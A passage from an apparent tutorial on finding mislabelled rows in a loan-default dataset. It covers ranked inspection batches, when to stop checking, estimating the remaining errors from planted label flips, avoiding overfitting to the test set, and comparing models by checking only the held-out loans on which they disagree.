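Including the five errors from the random sample, the inspector has found 295 of the 500, and the noise rate has fallen from 5% to about 2%. The last batch took about eight checks per error, while random checking of the remaining rows would take about 45, so the ranking is still useful when the time runs out. With more time, the inspector could continue until a batch contains only two or three errors, at which point the ranking is no better than chance. Stopping earlier is reasonable if each correction is worth less than the checks needed to find it.

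The planted flips can be used to estimate roughly how many errors remain. If the ranking found 75% of them in its first 700 rows, and real errors are equally easy to find, then the 290 errors found in the seven batches are about 75% of the total. That puts the total at about 387, with 97 left. The true number left in this example is 205. Real errors are usually harder to find than random flips, so this kind of estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

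Test accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop removing rows. appliedAI points out that there is no automatic cut-off for low-value rows, and that repeatedly removing rows and retraining will overfit the test set. The lender should therefore use the held-out loans only once, to compare the original model with the final one.

Before that comparison, the lender should choose the penalty again, because George and colleagues found that models usually needed less regularisation after suspicious rows were removed. The held-out labels contain errors too, but the lender only has to check those where the two models disagree, because loans that both models put in the same class can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 30 of the 1,000 loans, checking those 30 labels is enough to show which model is more accurate on the held-out set.
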